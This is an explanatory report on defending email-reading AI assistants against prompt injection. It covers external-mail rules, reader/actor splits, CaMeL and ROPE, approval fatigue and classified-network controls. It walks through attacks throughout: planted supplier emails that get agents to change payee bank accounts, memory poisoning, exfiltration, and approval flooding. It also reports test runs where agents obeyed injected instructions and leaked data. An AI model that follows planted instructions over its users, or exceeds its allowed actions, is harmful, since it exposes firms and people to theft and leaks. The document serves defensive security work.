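The DLP rule that stops Copilot from processing external email works in the preview. In Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026), a message from Google stayed in the inbox, but Copilot could no longer find it. The rule also covers mail that arrived before the administrator turned it on. It would remove the first step of EchoLeak, or a later attack like ReLeak, if the attacker wrote from outside the organization.

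But the rule checks only the sender's domain, not the message itself, according to Asböck's *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*. If a colleague forwards the supplier's note to Marta, the sender is now internal, so the rule would probably let the planted sentence through. Saving the supplier's attachment to SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, would have a similar effect, because Copilot still treats files there as trusted.

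Narisetty and colleagues identify a weakness in every scheme that labels text by source. Someone or something has to assign the first label, and that label will be wrong when a user pastes in a stranger's text. Software can reduce the danger by treating text as untrusted, including the quoted part of a forwarded message, unless it can establish the source, though many internal threads would then count as external.

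The rule can also exclude too much. Office 365 for IT Pros found that the rule treats mail from a sister company's tenant as external, even when the two tenants are formally linked. For Marta, who works mostly with supplier mail, it would make the assistant almost useless. The article suggests applying the rule only to likely targets such as executives, but an attacker could then email a junior employee who can open the same files.

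### One model to read and another to act

A firm that needs its assistant to process outside mail can split the assistant in two. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested this design on LLMail-Inject, a collection of attacks from a Microsoft challenge. The challenge's target was an assistant that could summarise and send email. Attackers tried to make it send a message the user had not requested, in one scenario containing a confidential budget figure.

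Cheng and Tsao began with 22,899 distinct attacks that had succeeded in the original challenge. Against a single gpt-5-mini model on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, 649 of them still worked. The researchers then tried those 649 on a design with four steps:

1. A reader model receives the raw email. Its only tool stores a summary.
2. The reader fills in a form with fields for the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and any action items.
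3. Ordinary software checks the form for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and phrases common in attacks.
4. An actor model, which can send email, receives the form and never sees the original message.

They also tested the form and the split separately.

| Design | Successful attacks out of 649 |
|---|---|
| One model, no form | 649 |
| One model with the form | 92 |
| Reader and actor, no form | 2 |
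| Reader and actor with the form | 0 |

The software check did not contribute to these results, because the researchers set it to record suspicious forms without blocking them. The first row is a little misleading because Cheng and Tsao selected the 649 attacks for having worked once. Models vary from run to run, so some of the attacks would probably have failed on a second attempt against the same single model. That could explain part of the drop to 92, but it could hardly explain the drop to 2.

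None of the 649 attempts succeeded, which puts the success rate below about 0.5% by the rule of three, but only for attacks like these. Cheng and Tsao did not test any attacks written to survive a summary and a handover. Even so, injected content reached 63.7% of the summaries. Cheng and Tsao conclude that the defence holds however convincing an injection is. This is true of the reader, which cannot send mail whatever it reads. But the actor can send mail, and it acts on text that an attacker has influenced, so by the privilege-drop principle it should lose that ability too.

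The model that reads untrusted email must also have no access to secrets. Dongol analyses an assistant in which a model without tools answers questions about an email and the user's private notes. Instructions injected through the email cannot make the assistant take an extra action, but they can make the model quote the notes in a reply the assistant was already going to send. Software can block this by tracking which text came from the notes, but it then also blocks legitimate replies based on them.

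Restricting what the reader can output makes that output safer. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which the reader must choose a category from a fixed list before the rest of the system trusts its answer. With eight categories, an attacker can influence at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits per email, too little to pass on an address or a new instruction. The attacker can still cause the reader to choose the wrong category, such as filing an urgent alarm under "general".

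### A supplier with a hijacked account

Alhindi tested an attack like the one on Marta against five AI agents that shared a small firm's invoice work. Each agent ran in its own compartment on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with computer-checked security proofs. The email agent could read the inbox and pass work on, but had no access to the bank or the firm's records.

The malicious email came from a supplier's usual address and contained a genuine invoice, along with an instruction for any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account before approving the payment. In 23 of 40 runs, the agents passed this instruction to the coordinator, which could edit the bank's list of payees. In 7 runs, the coordinator changed the account. The attacker received no money in the test because the invoices had already been approved with the old details, but the next payment would have used the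 new ones.

Each agent on its own satisfied Meta's Rule of Two. The team did not, because text could move between its members. Alhindi's check for this problem treats the team as a graph. Let R(U) be the set of agents that untrusted text can reach, directly or through other agents, and R(P) the set that private data can reach. The team is unsafe if

some agent a in R(U) ∩ R(P) can change state or send something out.

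Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a parser, an ordinary program that extracts only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. The note reached no agent in 40 runs, but so few runs would also be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%. The design is better evidence than the count, because no model reads the sender's wording any more. Someone who hijacked the supplier's email account could still send a false total.

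These figures come from one malicious email and an old model, gpt-4o-mini, so they are weak evidence of how often a current product would fail. The parser also works only because invoices have predictable fields, so it could not summarise a customer's complaint. For such tasks, Alhindi suggests denying every agent that untrusted text can reach either access to private data or the ability to act.

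### What Lockdown Mode leaves exposed

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Lockdown Mode on 13 February for business, education and healthcare plans. OpenAI meant it for a small group, such as executives and security teams, and considered it unnecessary for most users. In June the company began extending it to personal accounts and to small businesses that manage their own subscriptions.

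According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so ChatGPT cannot send data out by requesting an attacker's address. ChatGPT may also stop displaying images in ordinary answers, which closes the kind of route EchoLeak used. It cannot download files for analysis, and its research and agent modes are off.

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode leaves some features unchanged, including memory, file uploads and conversation sharing. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keeps its network access. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access and changes to connected services where these conflict with its protections. In company workspaces, administrators choose which connections remain. If they let ChatGPT send Outlook mail, an attacker may still be able to use that permission through a planted message. OpenAI advises against allowing such actions unless the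 administrator can confirm that an attacker would not see the result, which is clearly not possible when ChatGPT can email any address.

Users can also turn the setting off for one chat, so a planted message could try to persuade them to do so.

Cutting connections stops data theft because stolen data has to reach a place the attacker can read, but it doesn't stop a false summary, which only has to reach the user's screen. Software can't block that route without withholding the answer. A supplier's email could make ChatGPT report that a failed batch of castings had passed inspection, without any request leaving OpenAI's network. Narisetty and colleagues note that controls on actions do nothing about this kind of harm, and preventing it is explicitly outside the goals of CaMeL, one system that uses such controls.

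### Memory between sessions

Memory can undo a separation that works within each session. Suppose that on Monday Marta's assistant reads the supplier's note in a session that can't open files or send mail. It saves as fact the note's claim that the supplier's auditors receive contracts at a certain address. On Thursday, a session that can open files and send mail loads that memory. Each session satisfies the Rule of Two, but the attacker's text has reached a session that can open the contract and send it.

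Checking the sender does not solve this. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026), a paper on attacks that plant false memories, notes that authentication can confirm that a message is authorised for a domain but cannot determine "whether the content should become durable agent state". The services through which agents read mail also typically pass on the "From" line without the raw authentication data.

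The simplest remedy is to stop the assistant from saving memories in any session that reads outside mail. The assistant would then lose any preferences Marta mentioned while going through her inbox, and she would have to repeat them in a session that doesn't read outside mail. If the assistant needs to keep information about suppliers, the software can store those memories separately and treat them as untrusted whenever it loads them.

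### When to require stronger separation

Labels and the external-mail rule add useful layers of protection, but a firm should rely on them alone only if a leak would do little harm. If outside mail would otherwise share a context with data whose disclosure the firm could not undo, the firm should require at least a separate account, or a reader with no access to that data. It should require a separate tenant or network if a leak would seriously harm people who never agreed to the risk, or if the data would attract attackers capable of finding new flaws in the vendor's software.

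None of these measures ensures that a summary is accurate, so a person has to read the original message if a false summary could cause severe harm before anyone noticed the error.

Limiting an assistant's powers can reduce its usefulness fairly little. Alhindi also ran AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks with planted instructions, and gave each agent only the functions its task needed. The attack success rate fell from 48% to 7%. Without an attack, the agents completed 58% of their tasks instead of 68%, a difference that could be due to chance. These results are close to a best case because the benchmark's solutions showed which functions each task needed. An administrator who had to guess would probably grant more functions.

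Separating data is a greater burden when a task needs both the untrusted email and the sensitive data. If Marta's assistant could read only a deliveries mailbox, she could not ask it whether a supplier's new date breaches its contract. If she has ten such questions a day and each takes four minutes to answer by hand, she spends 40 minutes a day on them. She may be tempted to paste the supplier's email into another assistant that can open contracts, which would put untrusted text and the contract back in the same context. A parser that copies across only the order number and the new date would let her get the answer without that risk.

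## Fixed rules, human approval and ordinary software in place of the model

A parser that copies out an order number and a date treats every email in the same way, whatever else the email contains. Such software is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same result. But a vendor that calls its assistant deterministic could mean any of three things:

- **Action controls:** ordinary software limits what the model may do, for example by refusing to send mail to an address that is not on a list.
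- **A fixed plan:** the assistant settles its steps before it reads any untrusted text, so an email cannot add a step.
- **Rule-based software:** a conventional program does the whole job, and no model takes part.

Action controls limit what a model can do, but an attacker who takes over the model can still do anything within those limits. A fixed plan prevents the attacker from adding steps, but the attacker can still falsify the information those steps use. Rule-based software has no model to take over, but it will process a false invoice just as it would a real one.

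### Limits on what the assistant may do

Action controls apply after the model produces a tool call and before the surrounding software runs it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a sequence of checks for this stage. Rules that forbid an action come first and override everything else. Rules that permit low-risk actions come next, and a person decides whatever remains. The paper sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. Marta's software could refuse to email contracts outside the firm, save drafts without asking, and refer every other outgoing message to her.

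An allow-list names the recipients, websites or functions that the assistant may use. It doesn't stop attacks that go through a permitted entry. EchoLeak got data out through a permitted Microsoft service, and a supplier's hijacked address would probably be on Marta's list. People also write lists too broadly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of the active users of the command-line version had written their own rules for running commands without approval. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. A mail assistant's list is also too broad if it is the user's address book and the mail program adds every new correspondent to it.

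A cap limits how much the assistant can do in a given time. If Marta's assistant may order $2,000 of spare parts a day and someone reviews the orders every five working days, the most an attacker can spend before the review is

$2,000 × 5 = $10,000.

A cap of $500 per order with no daily total would be much weaker, because the attacker could place a hundred orders. Caps also give little protection when one action causes all the harm, as when the assistant emailed the contract.

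A delay gives someone time to cancel an action before it takes effect. A 30-minute hold on outgoing mail would have let Marta stop the contract from going out, but only if a notice had prompted her to check. Ordinary software should send that notice, since a hijacked model could leave the email out of its summary.

### A plan that no email can change

Action controls leave the model free to choose its steps after it reads an attacker's text. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They give six designs that follow this principle to varying degrees. In the simplest, the model picks from a short list of actions and never sees the results. In another, the model commits to its steps in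 advance. If asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. Text planted in a calendar entry cannot add a step, but it can change the email's contents.

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes a third design, which uses two models to resist prompt injection. One model plans and calls tools but never receives untrusted text, and the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. This is stricter than the reader-and-actor design that Cheng and Tsao tested, in which the acting model received a summary of the email.

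CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds labels and checks to the two models. Suppose Marta asks her assistant to find the new delivery date in a supplier's latest email and send it to Jonas in production. Following the account of CaMeL in *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the system would handle her request like this:

1. The planning model receives Marta's request and descriptions of the tools, but no email. It writes a short program:

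   ```
   email = latest_email(sender="supplier")
   date = extract("delivery date", email)
   send_email(to="Jonas", body=date)
   ```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. The second model reads the email and returns a date. The interpreter stores it under the name "date", and the planning model never sees it.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their labels.
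5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses it. The policy is a short function that a programmer wrote in advance.

The program now has no step that opens a contract, so a planted sentence about sending one to the auditors has no effect, and the attacker can only change the date.

The labels matter when the plan involves confidential information, as when Marta asks the assistant to send the contract to the address in the supplier's email. If an attacker has changed the address, a policy can still block the transfer because the new address doesn't belong to anyone allowed to read the contract.

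### Gaps in the guarantee

A plan written from the user's request alone can still let an attacker choose which tool the agent uses. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports a test in which the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With CaMeL's policies off, the planning model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so whoever controlled the file could choose which one ran. Two attacks succeeded this way.

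Labels can also miss information that leaks through a choice. Suppose a plan sends Jonas one stock phrase if a contract is worth over $1 million and another if it is not. Neither phrase contains text from the contract, but anyone who sees the message learns something about the contract's value. Dongol proves that labels do not protect every plan if they track data but not such choices. CaMeL does track choices, but *The LLMbda Calculus* found a case it misses, in which secret data determines whether the program skips a step.

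Connecting several protected agents creates another vulnerability. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) planted an instruction in a database of job applicants and asked a team of CaMeL agents to send a summary to a colleague. The coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents separately.

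### The cost in completed tasks

Other researchers have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when nobody was attacking. He et al. also recorded no successful attacks, but CaMeL completed about 20% fewer tasks and used about five times as many tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured a smaller overhead, just under three times for the median task.

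Much of the loss in completed tasks comes from the policy checks. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports three runs of each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 32 of the 48 runs with its policies off and 18 with them on. Some of these tasks tell the agent to make a payment according to a file, and a policy that treats the file as untrusted has to block the payment.

The model also completes fewer tasks because it must write its program before it sees what the tools return. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this effect with the policies off, on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The drop may therefore keep shrinking as models get better at planning.

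Better planning will not help when the next step depends on what an email says. The tasks in the *AgentDyn* (2026) benchmark force an agent to change its plan as it goes. For example, one asks it to follow the instructions in a colleague's email. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences on this benchmark and found that CaMeL completed none of the tasks.

ROPE, their own design, gives up the fixed plan. The agent reads mail and chooses its steps freely, and software checks where the sensitive details of each action came from:

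1. Before anyone uses the system, its operators list every tool that can change something or send data out, and every detail that could cause harm, such as a payment recipient.
2. For each task, a routing model reads the user's request and other trusted information, but no outside content. It decides which sources may supply each detail. If Marta asks for a reply to a colleague, the address may come from that colleague's authenticated mail.
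3. As the agent works, ordinary software records the origin of everything it reads. It relies on evidence such as a verified sender and ignores what a text claims about itself.
4. Before an action runs, the software requires each sensitive detail to appear whole in an accepted source. A trusted text that names "notevil.com" does not authorise "evil.com".

On AgentDyn, with the old model GPT-4o-mini, the ROPE defence cut the attack success rate from 49.6% to 0.3%. Without an attack, the agent completed 36.7% of tasks with ROPE, 46.7% with no defence and 18.3% with DRIFT, the strongest competing defence.

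The routing model is a weak point. With Gemini 3 Flash in that role, 5.8% of attacks succeeded because it loosened too many rules. When software stopped the model from loosening any default, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

Nikolaou and colleagues keep CaMeL's fixed plan and check all of it before the first step runs. Their software traces every route through the plan and looks for one that breaks a rule, such as by taking a drastic step without approval. If it finds one, it sends that route back to the planning model, which tries to repair the plan. A firm could use this to reject any plan that might send a file before someone has approved it.

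### A permitted payment to the wrong account

CaMeL and ROPE control where information may go. Neither can tell whether the information is true.

Suppose Marta asks her assistant to pay a supplier's latest invoice. The plan is to read the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and pay. An attacker who controls the supplier's mailbox has replaced the account number with their own. The second model extracts the number exactly as it appears, and the label correctly records that it came from the supplier's email. A policy that lets suppliers' emails provide account numbers would allow the payment to the attacker, while a policy that forbids this would also stop the assistant from paying honest invoices.

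In tests, fixed rules have both let attacks through and blocked legitimate requests. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes an agent that can mark chosen values as trusted when it writes its plan. Attacks on it succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs, and in both the attacker had replaced a payment file that the user had told the agent to obey. Ma and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked for an electricity bill to be paid. ROPE refused because the account number appeared only in the bill, and it would have refused an attacker's number for the same reason.

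Comparing the account number with a record from another source solves the problem for known suppliers. The assistant can use the email to identify the invoice and take the account number from the firm's own files. But the attacker must not be able to change those files through the assistant. In Alhindi's test with a hijacked supplier account, the agents sometimes changed the bank's list of payees. ROPE's security proof requires anything an agent writes into a trusted record to pass a check at least as strict as any later check that relies on the record. The firm still needs to confirm new suppliers and genuine changes of account by another route.

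Free text is harder still to check because there is no record to compare it with. Across all of Ma and colleagues' tests with fixed attacks, 51 attacks got past ROPE. In 23 of these, the harm was in what the agent told its own user, and in 21 it was in material sent to a permitted destination, such as a phishing link in a message to a colleague.

### How often people approve without checking

When no rule can settle a case, firms usually ask a person to decide. Software can block the action until that person approves it, whatever the model outputs, but the decision still depends on how carefully the person reads the request.

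Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. That figure alone is weak evidence, since most of the requests are probably harmless. The company's experiment with dangerous commands, in which testers refused only 13.6%, is stronger evidence. Testers also became less attentive, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. They had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had Claude Code's auto mode to promote.

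In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had given up reviewing agents' activity because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that automatic approval played a part in 80. Some users had switched off approval prompts because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session.

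The obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a system that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred, where a malicious request is likely to slip through among the routine ones. Choosing which actions to refer is difficult, though. When reviewers labelled 125 actions as risky or safe, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. An attacker might be able to do this through an email assistant by sending a flood of messages that each need a decision.

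People may pay more attention to a whole plan than to single steps. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that users read the plans, though many of the rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach rather than a suspicion of danger. CaMeL's programs would suit this kind of review, because they exist before the assistant opens any mail.

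### What an approver must see

A reviewer can also fail because the approval screen leaves out information needed to spot a problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an external auditor to receive only summary totals. A planted note makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks harmless, but the request doesn't show that the file contains the data the user wanted withheld.

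The researchers derive four principles for an approval screen:

- It quotes the user's original restriction word for word.
- It shows the exact action, file and recipient, taken from the software's own records and not from the agent's description. If any of these change after approval, the software checks again.
- It states the combined effect of the action and the steps before it, for instance that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows.
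- It links each statement to the evidence and shows where evidence is missing.

They tested these principles on 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests involving email, documents or purchasing. Half of the requests were malicious.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
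| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, original restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged by the four principles | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The adjusted estimate is that arranging it better reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the data are also compatible with no gain. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they used the log or the new screen.

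If a reviewer approves a fraction *a* of the attacks that reach them, approval multiplies the residual risk by *a*. With the best screen, *a* is about 0.24, which removes roughly three-quarters of the risk, but with testers like Anthropic's it is 0.86, which leaves most of the risk in place. Marta would probably do worse than Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, who met an attack in every second request, because she might see one in thousands. At 33 seconds per request, careful review would take her less than three minutes a day for five requests and 55 minutes for a hundred.

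Software can do part of the reviewer's job. Hossain and colleagues' screen uses evidence from a monitor, and they also had that monitor block actions directly, without asking a model or a person. With one agent, harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100 in 120. But the monitor needs a full record of what the agent did, and it caught fewer violations when part of the record was missing.

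Auto mode uses a model to judge each action, so it is not a deterministic control. After outside testers attacked it and Anthropic strengthened it, auto mode still missed 7% of the attacks in their test sets. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A firm should therefore use human approval to lower the risk, but should not rely on it alone to prevent severe, irreversible harm.

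### When to replace the model

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, and recommend building agents for narrower tasks. Some tasks are narrow enough to need no model. Whether a firm should use a model for a task depends on whether it can specify the input and the correct response in advance, and whether it can undo a mistake.

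| | The firm can undo mistakes | The firm cannot undo mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Structured input, known correct response** | Ordinary software | Ordinary software with action controls |
| **Language that needs interpreting** | A model within strict limits | A person reads the original and decides |

Ordinary software with fixed rules can handle order confirmations, because they have predictable fields and the firm can say exactly what should happen to each one. A model would contribute little and add the risk of prompt injection. A model is more useful for sorting general enquiries into folders, because people phrase them in many ways and a misfiled message is easy to move. It can choose from a fixed list of folders and have no other powers. A person needs to approve any email agreeing to change a contract, since the wording matters and the firm may be unable to withdraw its consent.

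Ordinary software can also fail. A supplier may change its invoice layout, and a badly written rule will make the same mistake on every message. When a message contains something unfamiliar, the program should therefore stop and pass it to a person. Suppose Marta's firm receives 400 invoices a month, and 360 come from ten suppliers with stable layouts. Ten parsers would handle those, and a clerk would spend two hours on the remaining 40, at three minutes each. A model can help write the parsers, as long as a programmer tests them and the model plays no part once they are running.

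Many jobs combine both kinds of work, and the firm can divide them. When a customer complains about a faulty pump, a parser can find the order number and a model can categorize the complaint. Software then looks up the order and opens a case, and an employee reads the customer's own words before deciding on a refund.

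## Classified information

A firm can absorb the cost of a mistaken refund. Governments classify information because its disclosure could harm national security, and often nobody can undo that harm. The US rules come from a 2009 executive order by President Barack Obama, reproduced in the Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2009). The order has three levels, based on the harm that officials could reasonably expect from an unauthorised disclosure:

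- **Confidential:** damage to national security.
- **Secret:** serious damage.
- **Top Secret:** exceptionally grave damage.

Under the order, a leak does not automatically declassify information, but a foreign intelligence service that has obtained a leaked file still has the information even if the file stays classified. Some secrets lose their value, such as a convoy's route once the convoy has arrived. Officials therefore set a date for declassification, normally no more than 25 years ahead. The order makes exceptions for information that would reveal a human source or the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. If a source's name leaks, the government can at best move that person to safety, and only if it learns of the leak in time.

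### Information may flow up but not down

Classified computer systems had to deal with untrustworthy programs long before language models. In the 1970s, David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE, a US research organisation, wrote a mathematical model of the problem. Every file and running program has a label L, made up of a level and a set of compartments, such as the names of particular operations. One label is at least as high as another (written ≥) if its level is at least as high and it includes all of the other's compartments. The model has two main rules:

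1. A program may read a file only if L(program) ≥ L(file).
2. A program may write to a file only if L(file) ≥ L(program).

A program running at Secret may therefore read an unclassified email but may not send one. The second rule applies even when the user has permission to see everything involved, because the program might be working against its user. If Marta's firm had enforced such labels, the mail server would have blocked her contract from going to an address with a lower label, whatever the model produced.

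The rules that keep secrets from reaching lower levels still let a Secret-level assistant read a stranger's email, including any instructions an attacker has planted in it. Biba's rules, which protect trusted records from untrusted text, address this risk. Under both sets of rules, an assistant that has read both a secret file and a stranger's email could not send anything to a lower level or change a trusted record, though it could still write a note for its user.

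The order requires anyone who reads a classified file to have a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know". Software that checks only the user's permissions enforces the need-to-know requirement poorly. If an administrator has opened a shared folder to a whole department, an assistant may show a user files they had no reason to look for.

Governments also keep classified networks separate and pass data between them through guards, which check everything that crosses. A guard may scan incoming files for malicious code and hold outgoing files until a person approves them. A data diode is stricter because its hardware carries data in only one direction. But a guard that checks only for malicious code and file formats will let through a sentence planted to manipulate an AI assistant.

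### Harmless facts that reveal a secret together

Officials may classify a collection of unclassified facts if the facts together reveal something that none of them reveals alone. Suppose Marta's firm also makes pumps for a navy. One email contains a delivery date for a submarine part, another a dock booking, and a third an engineer's travel plans. Together, the emails could reveal when the submarine will be out of service.

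The number of message combinations grows much faster than the mailbox. A mailbox of 200 messages contains 19,900 pairs (200 × 199 / 2), while one of 2,000 contains about two million. If one pair in 100,000 revealed something sensitive, the smaller mailbox would probably contain no such pair and the larger one about 20. A person would rarely notice them, but an assistant can search the whole mailbox in seconds, for its user or for an attacker.

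In November 2026, The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026) reported a break-in at a system that US intelligence agencies use to analyse public material. The breach affected the CIA and at least two other agencies. People familiar with it said that no classified material was at risk, but the article notes that commercially purchased data can be highly revealing when combined with other data.

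### What governments have authorised

The US Defense Department sorts cloud systems by "impact level". The table uses the definitions from DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) and Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

| Data | Impact level | Announced AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive but unclassified | IL5 | Microsoft 365 Copilot; Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on the GenAI.mil platform |
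| Up to Secret | IL6 | Azure OpenAI; agreements with eight companies |
| Top Secret | IL7 | Agreements with the same eight companies |

Copilot is the only tool in the table announced specifically as an email assistant. Carlson (2025), in *New AI capabilities available for Government environments*, wrote that the IL5 version could summarise email and draft replies in Outlook. That version launched without agents and could not draw on web pages unless an administrator allowed it. By April 2026, Microsoft had added a data-analysis agent and a tool that runs code (Jones, 2026, *Continuing our momentum*). One of the ReLeak attacks exploited a similar tool.

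GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025) explains that users need a military access card and a connection to the unclassified network. ChatGPT and Grok joined the site on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight companies with AI agreements for classified networks in May 2026, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight already had full authorisation. The Azure OpenAI service, which gives agencies access to OpenAI's models, had received approval for Secret and Top Secret systems by April 2025, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025). Neither announcement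 mentions an assistant that reads classified mail, though an agency could build one from these models. Another tool, CamoGPT, can process classified information on the military's Secret-level network but cannot reach the web, according to *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, an article from SOAA, a US special operations association.

An impact level certifies that a cloud system is secure enough for a certain kind of data, but it is weak evidence of how an assistant on that system will respond to a planted instruction. Neither the War Department nor Microsoft gave an attack success rate in these announcements.

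The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic's products in early 2026 arose from a dispute over contract terms and is not evidence of how well Claude resists prompt injection. Anthropic wanted terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use the products for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon declared the company a "supply-chain risk" and ordered its products off national security systems. A federal judge ruled in August that these actions were "illegal and baseless". In September, the department still expected to move its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

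In March 2024, the US House of Representatives barred its staff from using Copilot because its cybersecurity office feared that House data would leak to unapproved cloud services. In September 2025, the House announced that it would give staff a version of Copilot with stronger protections.

US and allied cyber agencies advise limiting AI agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but the War Department says GenAI.mil users deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents" in five months. Although many of those agents may do little more than apply saved instructions, the platform is approved for sensitive data.

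### The national security case for adoption

Pentagon officials argue that refusing these tools would also endanger the country. When GenAI.mil opened, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said there was "no prize for second place" in AI. The War Department says the platform has cut many tasks from months to days. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that the agreements for classified networks were "long overdue". She said much of the Pentagon's work is printing briefing papers, filling in forms and formatting talking points.

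Too much secrecy can also do harm. Under the executive order, an agency head may disclose classified information to people without clearance when necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life. In October 2026, the Pentagon began a pilot programme that uses AI to help manage classification. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that the memo behind the programme described outdated procedures as "endangering" the department's mission.

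These are good reasons to put language models on classified networks, but much weaker reasons to let the models read outsiders' text alongside secrets or act without approval. An assistant can format talking points without doing either. The claim about months and days comes from the department promoting the platform and concerns unclassified work. A hijacked assistant could also quickly find secrets that a foreign intelligence service would otherwise spend months searching for.

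Kahn wants users trained to resist automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The Pentagon may struggle to supervise rapid adoption, because the office responsible for its responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

Whether the benefits justify the risk depends on where the assistant runs and what it reads. The answers to the six questions differ across three common cases.

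### A secret in an unclassified mailbox

Staff sometimes put classified information in an unclassified email by mistake, which officials call a spill. The information stays classified even without markings, so a filter that looks for labels can miss it. An assistant that searches years of mail may find a spill that nobody noticed at the time.

Outsiders can email an assistant that is connected to the internet, and they could use an attack like EchoLeak to make it send them classified information. The government could not undo the leak and might never notice it. Such an assistant is unsuitable for classified work even with extra filters, because the mailbox should not hold classified information at all.

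An email-connected assistant is suitable for ordinary unclassified mail, with restrictions. Software outside the model should block every way of sending data to an outside address, including through images and links, and keep outside messages out of any session that can search old mail or files. When someone reports a spill (classified information in unclassified mail), staff should suspend the assistant and delete the information from its memory, saved conversations and search index as well as from the mailbox. An office whose staff often handle secrets on another network should leave the assistant off, because its mail is more likely to contain spills and facts that reveal a secret when combined.

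### An isolated classified network

On an isolated network, a stranger cannot email the assistant, and a hijacked assistant cannot send data to a server on the internet. This stops most attackers, but not insiders.

Suppose an analyst has a Secret clearance but no access to the compartment for a particular operation. He sends a colleague a message telling her assistant to save a summary of the operation's files in a folder they share. Her assistant can open the files, and the summary never leaves the network. The attack can work if the file store checks only her permissions. If the store enforces Bell and LaPadula's rules, the assistant takes on the compartment's label before it reads the files, and the store then blocks it from writing to the shared folder.

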